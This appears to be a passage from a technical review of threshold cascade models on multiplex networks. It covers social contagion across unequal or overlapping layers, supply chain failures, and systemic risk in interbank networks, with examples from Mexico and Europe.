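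Li and colleagues prove that splitting a network into layers never makes the final cascade larger when every active agent has one unit of influence. An agent has at least as many active neighbours in the merged network as in any single layer, so anyone who reaches the threshold in a layer also reaches it in the merged network. The same holds in every round, so splitting never makes anyone activate sooner.

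This reverses the order found with shares, where the OR rule always spreads at least as far as the merged rule. The results differ because one keeps the threshold share fixed when the links are sorted into groups, and the other keeps the count fixed. With a fixed share, the woman with eight contacts can act after one of them does, but with a fixed count she needs her two active contacts to be in the same group. Li and Jiang note that the effect Brummitt and colleagues found depends on Watts's threshold model.

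Kobayashi and Onaga's games suggest when each kind of threshold applies. A threshold on the share of active neighbours fits cases where inactive neighbours are a disadvantage, as when someone uses a messaging service that most friends do not. A threshold on the number of active neighbours fits cases where active neighbours add a benefit and inactive ones do no harm. Extra links then never make a node harder to activate, and in Kobayashi and Onaga's simulations the cascade window had a lower edge but no upper one. Merging layers can also overstate spread in models without thresholds. *Contact-based Social Contagion in Multiplex Networks* (2013) reports that when activity passes through individual contacts, merging the layers can overestimate its extent by up to a factor of two.

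Li and colleagues tested their argument on networks of 10,000 agents with an average of 20 neighbours, starting each cascade from one random seed and averaging over 500 runs. Splitting the links into layers made cascades slower and smaller, and both effects grew as thresholds rose. Three layers slowed cascades more than two. In random networks, the average path between agents lengthened from 3.4 steps in the merged network to 4.1 with two layers and 4.7 with three. A large transfer coefficient in one layer was enough for a global cascade, even if the other layer's was very small.

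Li and colleagues also found that a tiny third layer could turn a local cascade into a global one. This layer contained only 1% or 2% of the agents, but each active neighbour in it counted as five, while the average threshold was 3 or 3.5. They attribute the effect to susceptible groups that the tiny layer activates and joins together. Seed size is a simpler explanation for much of the effect. One active neighbour in the tiny layer was enough to activate almost any of its members, so a single seed could quickly activate most of the 100 or 200 agents there, and the cascade in the large layers then started from all the agents activated this way.

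## Unequal, overlapping and partly shared layers

Most results so far assume that layers are independent and that everyone can have links in all of them. Many worked examples also give the layers equal mean degrees. Real layers rarely meet these conditions. People have far more acquaintances than close friends, colleagues are often friends as well, and many people never join a given online network. Each of these differences shifts the cascade window, and some split it in two.

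### A second cascade window

Unicomb, Iñiguez and colleagues (2019) studied layers of unequal density in *Reentrant phase transitions in threshold driven contagion on multiplex networks*. They based their model on Robin Dunbar's theory of intimacy circles, in which people have limited time and attention and so keep a few close relationships and many weak ones. The model has a sparse layer of strong links and a dense layer of weak ones, and they let both layers gain links in a fixed proportion.

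On a single network where everyone has the same threshold, adding links eventually ends global cascades for good. With two unequal layers, cascades can stop and then return as links are added. Suppose the dense layer always has 20 times the mean degree of the sparse one. The dense layer passes through its cascade window while most people still have no links in the sparse layer. Cascades stop when the dense layer becomes too dense, then resume once people have about one sparse-layer link each on average, because the sparse layer has entered its own window.

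For independent Poisson layers, R = 0.18 and a vanishingly small seed, the cascade matrix gives the following windows, measured by the mean degree of the dense layer:

| Rule | First window | Second window |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.97 to 7.6 | 20.4 to 115 |
| Weighted, strong links outweigh all weak ones | 1.08 to 5.1 | 20.4 to 115 |
| Weighted, equal weights | 0.97 to 5.5 | none |
| AND | 1.08 to 5.1 | none |

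In the middle of the second window, a typical person might have three close friends and 60 acquaintances. Under the OR rule, one active friend is a third of that person's friends, which is enough to activate them regardless of the 60 acquaintances. In the gap between the windows, people have 13 acquaintances and 0.65 friends on average. One active acquaintance is too small a share to activate almost anyone, and friendships are too rare to connect the population, so under the OR rule each activation causes only about 0.7 more.

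### What each rule requires

Under the OR rule, unequal density is enough to produce two separate cascade windows, but only if the difference is large. At R = 0.18, one layer must be about 13 times as dense as the other. At smaller ratios, the sparse layer starts to carry cascades before the dense layer has stopped, so the windows merge into one wide one.

Under the weighted rule, the second window also requires friends to have enough extra weight to offset the larger number of acquaintances. With equal weights, one active friend among three friends and 60 acquaintances is 1/63 of the total, or under 2%. For that share to reach a threshold of 0.18, a friend must count at least 23.5 times as much as an acquaintance. For someone with one friend and 60 acquaintances, the ratio only has to be about 13. The denser the weak layer, the larger this ratio must be.

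Unicomb and colleagues found this in simulations of networks of a million nodes with very uneven degrees, in which the weak layer was 50 times as dense as the strong one. There was one window when the layers had equal weights, and a second emerged as they widened the gap between the layers' weights. The second window remained when they let weights vary widely within each layer.

Strong links also limit how far cascades in the first window can spread. Suppose two inactive people share a strong link and have only weak links otherwise. If the strong link carries more than a share 1 − R of each person's total weight, neither can activate before the other, even when all their other neighbours are active. If strong links outweigh everything else, hardly anyone with a strong link takes part in a cascade that spreads through weak ones. With mean degrees of 5 for weak links and 0.25 for strong links,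 at most 78% of the network can then activate. Under the OR rule, strong links don't protect these pairs, because enough active weak-link neighbours can activate either person.

Under the AND rule, Unicomb and colleagues found only one window, at low thresholds, and it disappeared when the layers had no links in common. The table above shows a window for independent layers because it uses a version of the rule that lets people without close friends ignore that layer. Unicomb and colleagues require a node to have neighbours in both layers, so someone with no close friends can never activate. When the close-friend layer is sparse, most people have no close friends, so the choice of version determines whether any cascade is possible.

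### More layers, more windows

Each further layer can add a window if its density differs enough from the others. Under the weighted rule, with R = 0.15 and very unequal weights, Unicomb and colleagues found three windows with three layers and four windows with four layers as the total number of links grew. They reported these as six and eight transitions, counting each edge of a window as one transition. The simulations used ten million nodes and a single seed. The ratio of densities between neighbouring layers determined where each window opened, and a larger ratio delayed the windows at high density.

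They conclude that multiplex networks can stay susceptible to global cascades at any level of connectivity, but this is true only if the layers become more unequal, or more numerous, as the network grows denser. If the number of layers and their relative densities stay fixed, then beyond some overall density even the sparsest layer has too many links for global cascades. In the example above, this happens at 115 acquaintances and 5.8 close friends. Still, many people have a hundred acquaintances and fewer than six close friends, so a mean degree in the hundreds does not guarantee safety.

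### Links that appear in both layers

When two nodes are linked in both layers, the activation of one counts toward the other's threshold in each layer. For OR nodes the second link is wasted, because it leads to a neighbor they already have. For AND nodes this overlap is the easiest way to meet the threshold in every layer.

To include overlap, Unicomb and colleagues treat a double link as a third type, which turns the cascade matrix into a 3 by 3 matrix. For two Poisson layers of equal density at R = 0.18, it gives these values of λ:

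| Overlap | OR rule, z = 7 | AND rule, z = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.78 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| 100% | 0.57 | 1.87 |

Greater overlap makes global cascades harder under the OR rule and easier under the AND rule, until both reduce to the single-layer case at full overlap. The OR rule's advantage for cascades is fairly robust. At z = 7, neither layer can carry a global cascade alone, but the two together can until about 82% of their links coincide. With AND nodes, global cascades require an overlap of at least about 61%, even at the most favorable density. The earlier finding that a second layer of AND nodes nearly eliminates cascades therefore depends heavily on the layers being independent, and requiring agreement from both friends and colleagues adds little protection when they are mostly the same people.

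AND cascades that rely on double links need more than one such link per person on average, since otherwise the double links don't connect the network. If one layer is much denser than the other, these cascades are hard to get except at the lowest thresholds. Suppose the dense layer has 20 times as many links as the sparse one. Even if every sparse-layer link is also in the dense layer, the sparse layer must have a mean degree above 1, so people have more than 20 dense-layer neighbours on average. One active neighbour is then less than about 5% of a typical person's dense-layer neighbours. This is why Unicomb and colleagues found the AND window only at low thresholds, and why it grew when they made the densities more equal or raised the overlap.

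### Simulated cascades on a Twitter network

To test whether the second window persists outside random networks, Unicomb and colleagues built a two-layer network of 370,544 users from French-language tweets posted between 2014 and 2018. Two users share a strong link if each has mentioned the other in a tweet, and a weak link if one follows the other. The mean degree is 5.4 in the mention layer and 163 in the follower layer. The overlap is 0.45, meaning that 45% of mention links join pairs who also share a follower link. Only 1.5% of follower links join pairs who mention each other.

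Unicomb and colleagues simulated cascades on a network whose links came from data. They chose the thresholds and weights themselves. For each setting, they ran 1,000 simulations, each starting with one random active user, and counted how often at least 5% of users followed. To study other densities, they removed links at random to make the network sparser and used a model of network growth to make it denser, up to a total mean degree of 1,000.

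Two cascade windows appeared under both the OR rule and the weighted rule with very unequal weights, and the observed network lay inside the upper one. With R = 0.1 and equal weights, cascades became extremely rare once the total mean degree passed about 30. When a mention link counted about 80 times as much as a follower link, they became that rare only above about 300. The observed network has a total mean degree of 166, so cascades were extremely rare in it with equal weights but not with the unequal weights.

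This is good evidence that the second window can survive the uneven degrees, overlap and short loops of a real network, which the theory on random layers leaves out, but it is weak evidence about how anything spreads on Twitter. Nobody measured whether a mention link carries 80 times the influence of a follower link, or whether users respond at all to the fraction of their contacts who are active. The simulations also treated following as mutual, so an account with many followers could activate only after a certain fraction of them were active. Real users mostly see posts from the accounts they follow, and counting only those accounts as contacts would change the degrees and probably the windows.

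### Layers that only some people belong to

A second window can also appear when all links have equal weight, if only some people belong to a second layer. Zhuang and colleagues gave everyone Poisson links in a base layer with mean degree b. A share α of people also belonged to a second layer, where their mean degree was b/α. The second layer therefore has the same number of links for any α, and α sets whether those links are spread thinly over nearly everyone or concentrated in a small group.

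With α = 0.99, there was one cascade window, and a calculation for the merged network predicted the simulated cascades almost perfectly. With α = 0.1, two windows appeared and the merged calculation failed. The cascade conditions at R = 0.15 show the size of the error, with windows measured by the base layer's mean degree b:

| α = 0.1 | First window | Second window |
|---|---|---|
| Layers kept separate | 0.10 to 0.66 | 1.12 to 7.2 |
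| Merged, links rematched at random | 0.16 to 0.62 | 2.5 to 5.0 |

The first window comes from cascades in the small group. When b is 0.5, its members have an average of five second-layer links each, a good density for cascades, while the base layer is still in fragments. These cascades meet the definition of global but are not large, because they can reach only members and people whose fragment of the base layer contains a member, about 18% of the population in total. The window closes once b passes 0.66, because members then have too many neighbours for one active neighbour to activate them. The second window opens when the base layer becomes dense enough for cascades to spread among everyone else.

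Both calculations give two windows, so a second window is not in itself a sign that layers matter. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that four transitions can also occur on a merged network. The merged calculation misplaces the second window and fails to predict cascades at b = 2 and b = 6, both well inside the true window.

The response rule can't be the cause, because with equal weights, erasing the labels from the actual network would leave every cascade unchanged. The merged calculation also rematches all the link ends at random, which preserves each person's total number of links but changes who is linked to whom.

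When α = 0.1, members are 10% of the population but have 55% of all link ends. After rematching, a non-member's link therefore leads to a member 55% of the time. In the layered network it does so only 10% of the time, because non-members have only base-layer links and members' extra links all lead to other members. Members have 22 neighbours on average, which makes them very hard to activate when b is 2. Most of their links in the layered network go to other members, but rematching spreads these links through the population, so that members block cascades.

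Zhuang and colleagues describe this in terms of degree correlation, the tendency of well-connected people to be linked to one another, where 0 means no tendency and 1 a perfect match. With α = 0.1, the correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.79 in the layered networks and was negligible after merging. With α = 0.99 it was negligible in both, which is why merging did no harm. In a milder test, where members had the same mean degree in both layers, the correlation for α = 0.1 reached about 0.2 and the merged calculation was already visibly wrong. A researcher could therefore check whether merging is safe by first measuring this correlation, although this would not reveal errors that arise when people apply separate thresholds to separate layers.

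At α = 0.166 the two windows joined, leaving only a change of slope in cascade size where they met. Zhuang and colleagues point out that extra transitions make cascades harder to predict from an estimate of the mean degree. Cascades that stop as a network grows denser can start again as it becomes denser still.

Zhuang and colleagues also varied clustering, the tendency of a node's contacts to be linked to each other. They found that more clustering made cascades rarer and smaller when the mean degree was low, but more likely and larger when it was high. When links are scarce, closing a triangle uses up a link that could have reached a new part of the network, but with plenty of links, a triangle can supply the second active neighbour that a stable node needs.

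### When the same people are well connected everywhere

Degree correlation can also mean that people with many links in one layer have many in the other. The effect of this kind of correlation also depends on density. In two Poisson layers under the OR rule at R = 0.18, λ at z = 0.7 rises from 1.40 when degrees are unrelated to 2.39 when each person has the same degree in both layers but different neighbours. At z = 7, the same change lowers λ from 1.78 to 1.32.

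At low density, one active neighbour can tip almost anyone, so cascades spread more easily when some people have many links in both layers. At high density, one active neighbour can tip only people with few neighbours in some layer. If degrees match across layers, these people also have few neighbours in the other layer and so pass the change to fewer people. If degrees are unrelated, a person with three friends might have ten colleagues to influence.

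Battiston and colleagues describe a similar reversal in Wang and colleagues' model of social reinforcement. There too, matching degrees hindered spreading when it was difficult and helped it when it was easy. They reduced the final number of adopters when the chance of transmission was low and increased it when the chance was high. Opposite degrees, where people with many contacts in one layer have few in the other, had the reverse effects.

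### A few shared members can be enough

Layers can also have mostly different members. In *Epidemics in partially overlapped multiplex networks*, Buono, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues (2013) studied how a disease that can pass through a single contact spreads across two layers that share only some of their nodes. Sharing even a tiny fraction of nodes abruptly changed the epidemic threshold, the transmission level above which outbreaks become large. The layer in which the disease spread less easily took on the other layer's threshold.

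With threshold cascades, the number of shared members matters more. Suppose a cascade has activated nearly everyone in one layer, and 1% of the second layer's members also belong to the first. Under the OR rule, these people act as seeds in the second layer. At R = 0.18, that many seeds raise the upper edge of a random layer's window from 5.76 to about 9.2. A few shared members can thus carry a cascade into a layer that looks safe against single shocks, but in a still denser layer the cascade would stop near them.

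### Firms that fail when one input runs out

All the networks above have two-way links, but supply chains run in one direction, from supplier to customer, and a firm usually needs several different inputs. Kluge and Kuehn model each type of product as a layer. A firm fails when all its suppliers of any one product have failed. This is the OR rule with R = 1, and it fits a firm that can't replace one input with another, such as a baker who has flour but no yeast. They assume that a firm with no suppliers of a product doesn't need it.

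In the simplest version, all L layers have the same degree distributions, and a firm's numbers of suppliers and customers are unrelated. Let P(1) be the probability that a firm has exactly one supplier of a given product, and let z be the mean number of suppliers per product, which is also the mean number of customers. The cascade condition follows in three steps.

1. Follow a link from a failed firm to a customer. Only a share P(1)/z of links in a layer lead to a customer with no other supplier of that product, because there are z links per firm and P(1) of them are sole supplies.
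2. That customer fails. It has Lz customers of its own on average, over all L layers.
3. Multiplying the two numbers gives the further failures per failure, and z cancels:

$$L\,P(1)>1$$

With Poisson degrees, P(1) is ze<sup>−z</sup>, which is at most 1/e. L must therefore exceed e (about 2.72), so global cascades need at least three layers. With three, they are possible when z is between 0.62 and 1.51. With two-way links and a threshold above one half, the same range required four layers because the cascade had to switch layers at every step, whereas here a failed firm can affect customers in every layer.

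The condition depends only on how often firms have exactly one supplier of a product. While failures are rare, a firm with two suppliers of each product is as safe as a firm with 50. At z = 1 with three layers, firms have a sole supplier for 37% of products. Each failure causes about 1.10 more, and a cascade that takes hold reaches about 90% of firms. If firms found a second supplier for one in ten of these sole-source products, each failure would cause fewer than one more, which would protect the network from a single failure.

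Kluge and Kuehn use supply chains as motivation and don't test the model on data from firms. The model leaves out inventory, which lets a firm survive for a while without deliveries, and the chance of finding a new supplier. Both would slow or stop failures. But the model also assumes that losing one of several suppliers does no damage, which makes it underestimate failures.

### Differences between firms can make the onset sudden

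Real firms don't all need the same inputs. In a second version, Kluge and Kuehn give each firm a role, which determines what it sells and how likely it is to need each product. With three roles, firms in the first two buy all three products, while firms in the third buy each product with probability p. The cascade condition becomes (2 + p)P(1) > 1. If the number of suppliers follows a Poisson distribution, this can hold only when p is above e − 2, or about 0.72.

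Just above that value, the onset of cascades is sudden. With p = 0.8, global cascades first become possible at z = 0.78, where they already reach roughly 40% of firms. With p = 1, their size grows smoothly from zero. The onset changes from sudden to smooth at p of about 0.92.

This happens because firms with two suppliers of some product don't help a cascade start, but once many firms have failed, both suppliers may be among them. If a lower p delays the onset to a higher density, there are more of these firms when cascades become possible, and they speed up the spread. The sudden onset in the mixture of OR and AND nodes came from two different response rules, but here every firm follows the same rule and the pattern of who needs what is enough to produce it.

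### One network with two sizes of cascade

Kluge and Kuehn then joined two groups of firms, each with three roles. One kind of downstream firm also buys from the upstream group, but no upstream firm buys from the downstream group, so failures can spread between the groups only from upstream to downstream. Downstream firms need every product made in their own group, while upstream firms need each product made in theirs with probability 0.91, which makes the upstream group slightly more robust.

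The cascade condition gives a range from 0.62 to 1.51 for the downstream group and a narrower range inside it, from 0.91 to 1.10, for the upstream group. In the outer parts of the wider range, cascades stay in the downstream group and reach at most half the network. In the narrower range, they can start upstream and reach nearly the whole network. Simulations with five million firms and one seed per thousand agreed closely with the calculated cascade sizes.

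Kluge and Kuehn found different results for single failures. They generated networks of a million firms and tried 500 separate starting points for each value of z. At z = 1, inside the inner range, under 1% of starting points led to a cascade through both groups, and around 25% led to a cascade confined to the downstream group. The usual size calculation predicts only the larger cascade.

These percentages follow from the branching calculation. At z = 1, each upstream failure causes on average only 1.004 more upstream, so even an upstream seed has less than a 1% chance of starting an upstream cascade. Each downstream failure causes on average 1.10 more downstream, and a downstream seed has about an 18% chance of starting a downstream cascade. For an upstream seed that chance is higher, about 31%, because its customers include downstream firms. Half of the firms are in each group, so the overall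 chance of a downstream cascade is the average of the two, just under 25%.

The usual calculation misses the smaller cascade because of the order of its limits. It seeds a fixed fraction of the whole network, finds the final cascade size, and only then lets that fraction shrink towards zero. However small the fraction, a very large network still has many seeds in the upstream group, and one of them sets off a cascade there. But a single failure downstream cannot reach the upstream group, and a single failure upstream usually dies out there after spreading to customers.

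The relative frequency of the two sizes depends on which group is more robust. When Kluge and Kuehn made the downstream group slightly more robust, about 10% of starting points led to each size at z = 1. They also point out that the calculated size may never occur after a single failure. If two separate upstream groups supply one downstream group, the calculated size includes all three, but a single failure can bring down at most one upstream group and the downstream group.

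Some of these effects don't require separate groups. In another example, with 41 roles, failures could travel in both directions between a fragile group and a robust one. The window had a range of densities with nearly complete cascades next to a range with smaller ones, but each density had only one typical cascade size. Two typical sizes at the same density require one-way dependence. With that dependence, the average size of past cascades would be a poor guide for someone assessing a supply network, because at z = 1 nearly all of them would have stopped at half the network and the few others would have reached almost all of it.

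## When failure in one layer weakens a node in another

Under all the response rules so far, a node that activates does so in every layer at once. But a bank or firm that fails in one layer often keeps operating in another. A bank can lose heavily on foreign exchange and go on lending, and a manufacturer can close its shops and keep its factories. Either setback leaves the node less able to absorb the next shock, so failure in one layer affects the node mainly by lowering its threshold in the other.

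### A core business and a subsidiary

Burkholz, Leduc and colleagues (2015), in *Systemic risk in multiplex networks with asymmetric coupling and threshold feedback*, modelled firms that each run a core business and a subsidiary. Each business has partners in its own sector, which form one layer, and it fails by Watts's rule once a large enough share of those partners has failed. If the core fails, the subsidiary closes with it. If only the subsidiary fails, the core survives with a lower threshold:

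$$R_{\text{core}}\;\to\;(1-\kappa)\,R_{\text{core}}$$

The coupling strength κ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a core business has five partners and a threshold of 0.3. If one partner fails, the failed fraction is 0.2, so the business survives. With κ = 0.4, losing its subsidiary cuts the threshold to 0.18, and one failed partner is then enough to make the business fail.

At κ = 0 the subsidiary has no effect on the core, so the core's layer behaves as if it were isolated. At κ = 1 each business depends completely on the other, and the firm fails as soon as it reaches the threshold in either layer, which is the OR rule. Values of κ between 0 and 1 give the intermediate cases.

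Burkholz and colleagues identify full mutual dependence with the interdependent networks that Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues introduced in 2010 in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Those networks have the same dependence between layers, but within a layer nodes fail by being cut off from the main group, as in mutual percolation, rather than by reaching a threshold. Battiston and colleagues write that layers can make cascading failures larger and more abrupt, but they are discussing this kind of percolation, so their claim does not automatically apply to threshold cascades.

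### How a small change in coupling brings down the core

Burkholz and colleagues used two random layers with a mean degree of 5. They drew the core thresholds from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. About 0.14% of these thresholds are below zero, so those core businesses fail at the start. Without coupling, each failure causes about 0.56 further failures, and the total stops at 0.45%.

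They then coupled this safe layer to a riskier one. In two of their examples, the subsidiary thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.5. Their mean was 0.5 in one example and 0.2 in the other, so 16% and 34% of subsidiaries, respectively, failed at the start. In simulations of 10,000 firms, a slight increase in κ took the core layer from almost no failures to almost complete failure. When the subsidiary thresholds averaged 0.6 and varied little, no large cascade occurred.

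To estimate where the jump can begin, suppose the worst case, in which every subsidiary has already failed and every core threshold has been multiplied by 1 − κ. Counting failures as before, each core failure causes one more when κ is about 0.204. By this count, even losing every subsidiary cannot bring down the core layer if κ is smaller. The full equations give a slightly lower critical value, 0.18, because they include core businesses that fail only after several partners have. A fall in the average core threshold from 0.30 to about 0.25 is therefore enough to make a very safe layer able to collapse.

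Above the critical value, fewer subsidiaries have to fail before the core layer collapses. At κ = 0.3 the simple count suggests 55%, but the full equations give a figure nearer 45%. The difference comes from feedback, in which each core failure closes a subsidiary, which pushes other subsidiaries towards failure, and those failures weaken more cores.

The shocks here are much larger than the vanishingly small seeds used to define a global cascade. A supervisor could read the result as a warning about a bad year in a side business, but not as evidence that one failed subsidiary could start a collapse.

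### Would a merged firm be safer?

Burkholz and colleagues also asked whether firms should combine their two businesses. They compared the two layers with a merged network in which each firm has the partners of both businesses and a threshold equal to the sum of their thresholds. The layered network was safer only under weak coupling. Above the critical value, it was riskier for most of the subsidiary thresholds they tried. They conclude that a firm with strongly coupled businesses may underestimate its risk if it looks only at merged data.

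Adding the thresholds heavily favours the merged firm. Suppose a firm has five partners in each business and can survive the failure of 30% of its core partners and 50% of its subsidiary's. That is 1.5 partners in one business and 2.5 in the other, or 4 out of 10 after a merger, so the merged threshold should be the average, 0.4. The sum is 0.8, which lets the merged firm survive the failure of almost eight partners, about twice as many as its two parts could.

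This choice can reverse the comparison. When subsidiary thresholds have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the equations for the merged network give a final failure rate of about 8% if the thresholds are added and nearly 100% if they are averaged. The claim that strongly coupled firms would do better to merge therefore depends on the definition of the merged firm, although the critical coupling does not.

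### Who loses first when a bank fails

The order in which debts are repaid can also couple layers. When a bank fails, its shareholders bear losses first, then its junior lenders, then its senior lenders. *Cascades in multiplex financial networks with debts of different seniority* (Brummitt and Kobayashi, 2015) treats junior and senior loans between banks as two layers.

All loans in their model are the same size. A bank's threshold R is its capital divided by the total it has lent to other banks. A bank goes into junior default when its losses exceed its capital. It then repays its senior lenders in full and its junior lenders nothing. If its losses exceed its capital plus its junior debts, it goes into senior default and repays neither group.

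At R = 0.18, a bank that has made five loans has capital worth 0.9 of a loan, so one bad loan puts it into junior default. If it has even one junior lender, that lender's claim absorbs the shortfall and the senior lenders get their money back. Losses on both kinds of loan count against the same capital, so a second layer adds no new way for a bank to fail and only affects which other banks lose money next.

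For random layers and a vanishingly small seed, their cascade condition reduces to one product:

$$\lambda=\big(z_J+e^{-z_J}z_S\big)\,P(X\le 4)>1$$

Here z<sub>J</sub> and z<sub>S</sub> are the average numbers of junior and senior loans that a bank makes, and X is a Poisson variable with mean z<sub>J</sub> + z<sub>S</sub>. The first factor is the average number of lenders that a newly failed bank hurts. Its junior lenders, z<sub>J</sub> on average, always lose money. Early in a cascade, its senior lenders lose money only if the bank has no junior lenders, which has probability e<sup>−z<sub>J</sub></sup>. The second factor is the chance that a lender that loses money is vulnerable, meaning that it has made at most five loans in total.

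| Senior loans per junior loan | Cascade window, total loans per bank |
|---|---|
| All loans of one kind | 1.00 to 7.48 |
| 1 | 1.34 to 5.65 |
| 1.79 | 1.34 to 5.09 |
| 5 | 1.18 to 5.45 |

Lending only at the senior level is no safer than lending only at the junior level, because seniority protects a lender only if someone else is junior. At seven loans per bank, λ is 1.21 when every loan has the same seniority, 0.62 with equal numbers of senior and junior loans, and 0.50 with 1.79 senior loans per junior loan. Brummitt and Kobayashi found the narrowest window at that last ratio, and more generally put the best mix at roughly 50% to 100% more senior loans than junior ones.

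The best ratio rises as capital falls, so banks that have just taken losses elsewhere would need a larger senior share. It also changes with the shape of the network. With a degree distribution modelled on Brazilian interbank lending, in which a few banks have very many links, the best ratio was near 2.3. At 8.5 loans per bank, the average in Brazil, large cascades occurred in simulations when the junior share was small or large, but not in between. The researchers did not know the Brazilian banks' capital or the seniority of the loans, so these results are weak evidence about Brazil itself.

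Dividing loans into more levels of seniority narrows the window further. At R = 0.3, global cascades can occur with one level but not with two equal ones. By contrast, dividing a network into more layers widened the window under the OR rule.

The result assumes that banks do not reduce their capital when more of their lending becomes senior, although they might well do so because the loans look safer. Banks also would not necessarily choose the best mix, because each lender prefers to be senior regardless of the effect on the system. The model also leaves out the higher interest that junior lenders would demand.

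### Thresholds, shared losses and fire sales

A more important assumption is that a bank in junior default repays its junior lenders nothing, however small its shortfall. Suppose the bank above has €0.9 million of capital, has made five loans of €1 million each, and owes €1 million to each of two junior lenders. If one borrower fails and repays nothing, the bank is only €0.1 million short, but in the threshold model both junior lenders lose their full €1 million. The bank's loss of €1 million therefore causes its lenders to lose €2 million.

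In the loss-sharing method Eisenberg and Noe introduced in 2001, the two lenders would divide the shortfall and lose €50,000 each. Capital absorbs part of the loss at every step, so the amount passed on shrinks. Brummitt and Kobayashi cite the view that loss sharing is better suited to normal times than to the default of a large bank. Lenders may eventually recover most of their money, but a bank that needs cash this week cannot wait. The threshold rule fits the short run better but overstates the final losses.

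Most measurements of real banks use neither method. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) describes two others. The first, DebtRank, lets losses spread before any bank defaults. If a borrower loses 30% of its capital, its lenders write down their loans to it by 30%, lose some of their own capital, and pass losses on to their own lenders. The second models fire sales. A bank in trouble sells assets, the price falls, and every other bank that holds the same assets loses money, even if it has no contract with the seller.

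DebtRank has no threshold, which changes the effect of extra links. Caccioli reports work by Bardoscia and colleagues, who added links while holding each bank's total lending and borrowing constant. Under DebtRank, the system became less stable on average. The cascade window has an upper edge only because threshold models assume that small losses have no effect, and DebtRank drops that assumption.

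Caccioli reports that threshold models calibrated to real interbank lending usually produce little contagion. One explanation is that they leave out other channels of contagion. He and his co-authors tested this on the Austrian interbank network, with an assumed degree of similarity between the banks' other investments. When the similarity was high enough, loan defaults and falling asset prices could together destabilise the system, even though neither produced large cascades alone.

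Comparisons of these models with actual failures are rare. Caccioli describes one that used a threshold model of shared assets, calibrated to the 2007 balance sheets of US commercial banks. The model had some success in identifying which banks failed between 2008 and 2011. This is evidence for thresholds combined with fire sales, but it does not isolate the contribution of either.

### Mexico, with four markets measured every day

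Poledna, Molina-Borboa and colleagues (2015) give the most direct estimate of the risk missed by studying a single layer, in *The multi-layer network nature of systemic risk and its implications*. They used central bank data on 43 Mexican banks from 2007 to 2013, which recorded daily how much each bank would lose in each market if another defaulted. The four layers were deposits and loans, securities, foreign exchange and derivatives. They simulated the failure of each bank in turn and used DebtRank to calculate the share of all interbank assets it would affect.

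Deposits and loans, the layer that earlier studies had usually relied on, accounted for only about a tenth of the total, even though they made up roughly a third of all exposures on 30 September 2013, about as much as securities or foreign exchange. The total for all four markets was also larger than the sum of the four separate results. A loss can reach a bank through derivatives and leave it through foreign exchange, and a calculation for either market alone misses that path.

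The combined calculation adds up each pair of banks' exposures across the four markets, so it runs on a merged network. The missing 90% is therefore the error from leaving layers out and is not evidence against merging them. Merging is reasonable here because every exposure is a sum of money that would come out of the same capital.

The result is also consistent with the finding that extra layers can block cascades. In the comparison of merged and layered windows, R stayed the same when links were added, which for a bank would mean raising capital in step with its lending. Poledna and colleagues held each bank's actual capital fixed and added exposures, so each further market left the banks less protected. Under those conditions, one layer alone should give an underestimate, and the useful finding is the size of that underestimate.

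The data also bear on two structural assumptions, that layers are independent and that short loops are rare. Of all pairs of banks linked in at least one of two markets, only 8% to 19% were linked in both, about as many as expected by chance except for a slight excess between derivatives and foreign exchange. The assumption of independent layers therefore fits these links better than it fits ties between friends and colleagues. However, banks' degrees were correlated between markets, with coefficients of 0.20 to 0.58 in 2013. The combined network was also dense, with about a third of all possible links, so calculations that assume few short loops do not apply to it.

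### European banks

In *Multi-layered interbank model for assessing systemic risk*, Montagna and Kok (2016) modeled 50 large banks in the European Union, each with two thresholds. A bank must keep its capital above 8% of its risk-weighted assets and its cash above 5% of its deposits and short-term borrowing. The model's three layers are long-term loans, short-term loans and shared holdings of securities.

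Failure in one layer weakens a bank in the others through its balance sheet:

1. A borrower fails, and its long-term lenders lose capital.
2. A lender whose capital falls below the minimum stops renewing its short-term loans to other banks.
3. Those banks run short of cash and sell securities.
4. The price falls, which reduces the capital of every bank that holds the same securities.

A bank that still cannot meet its requirements defaults, and the sequence starts again.

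In simulations of one bank's failure on 50,000 different networks, the failure never caused another default when only long-term loans were active. The worst outcome was 12 defaults with only short-term loans and 5 with only shared securities. With all three layers active, the worst outcome was 42 defaults, compared with 17 if the separate effects had added up. For most of the 50 banks, failure caused no substantial contagion.

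Montagna and Kok used real balance sheets from the end of 2011, but they had no data on who had lent to whom. They generated the loans from published figures on where each bank did business, and assigned the securities at random. The figure of 42 is also the most extreme result from a very large number of trials. It shows how far the channels can amplify one another, but not that European banks were ever linked in such a dangerous way.

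Aarab, Gottron and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network*, filled much of this gap with recorded exposures among 114 euro-area banking groups in June 2021. The results from their version of the same model were mostly reassuring. Most failures caused no others, a few caused 10 to 15, and one caused 43, in a chain that took in more than half of the system's capital. A bank's size was a poor predictor, since some smaller banks caused contagion and some large ones did not.

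These figures depend heavily on how much cash a bank needs. In the runs above, the requirement was 5% of deposits and short-term funding. Doubling it added an average of 8 defaults to the cascades started by the ten most dangerous banks. At 20%, each of those ten brought down about 75 others. Aarab and colleagues interpret this uniform result as a ceiling set by the network. But so strict a requirement may instead leave many banks short of cash before any bank has failed, in which case the network would have little effect on the result.

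They also calculated DebtRank for separate markets, and their results differ from the Mexican ones. For long-term loans and securities, the sum of the separate effects tended to be larger than the combined effect. For the two short-term markets, the differences were small and went in both directions. Adding up separate results misses losses that cross between markets, but it can also count the same capital twice, because a bank can lose all its capital in each separate calculation but only once in the combined one. Which error is larger may well vary between banking systems, so the combined effect does not always exceed the sum, as it did in Mexico.

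Merging the layers caused a different problem in the euro area, because it hid which banks mattered in each market. The most dangerous bank in the market for long-term loans was not the most dangerous in securities. The merged network's pattern of connections was much like that of the securities layer, and it largely hid the few highly connected banks that dominated lending. A supervisor might safely merge the layers to find only the total loss from counterparties, but would have to keep them separate to decide which bank needs more cash and which needs more capital.

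These experiments all start with the failure of a single bank. In *On the origin of systemic risk*, Montagna, Covi and Torri instead define systemic risk as the probability that many banks enter distress at the same time. This definition also covers a shock that hits many banks together, which a model of one initial failure leaves out. They calibrated a multilayer stress test to data covering about 96% of euro-area bank assets between 2014 and 2018.

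### From supply chains to banks

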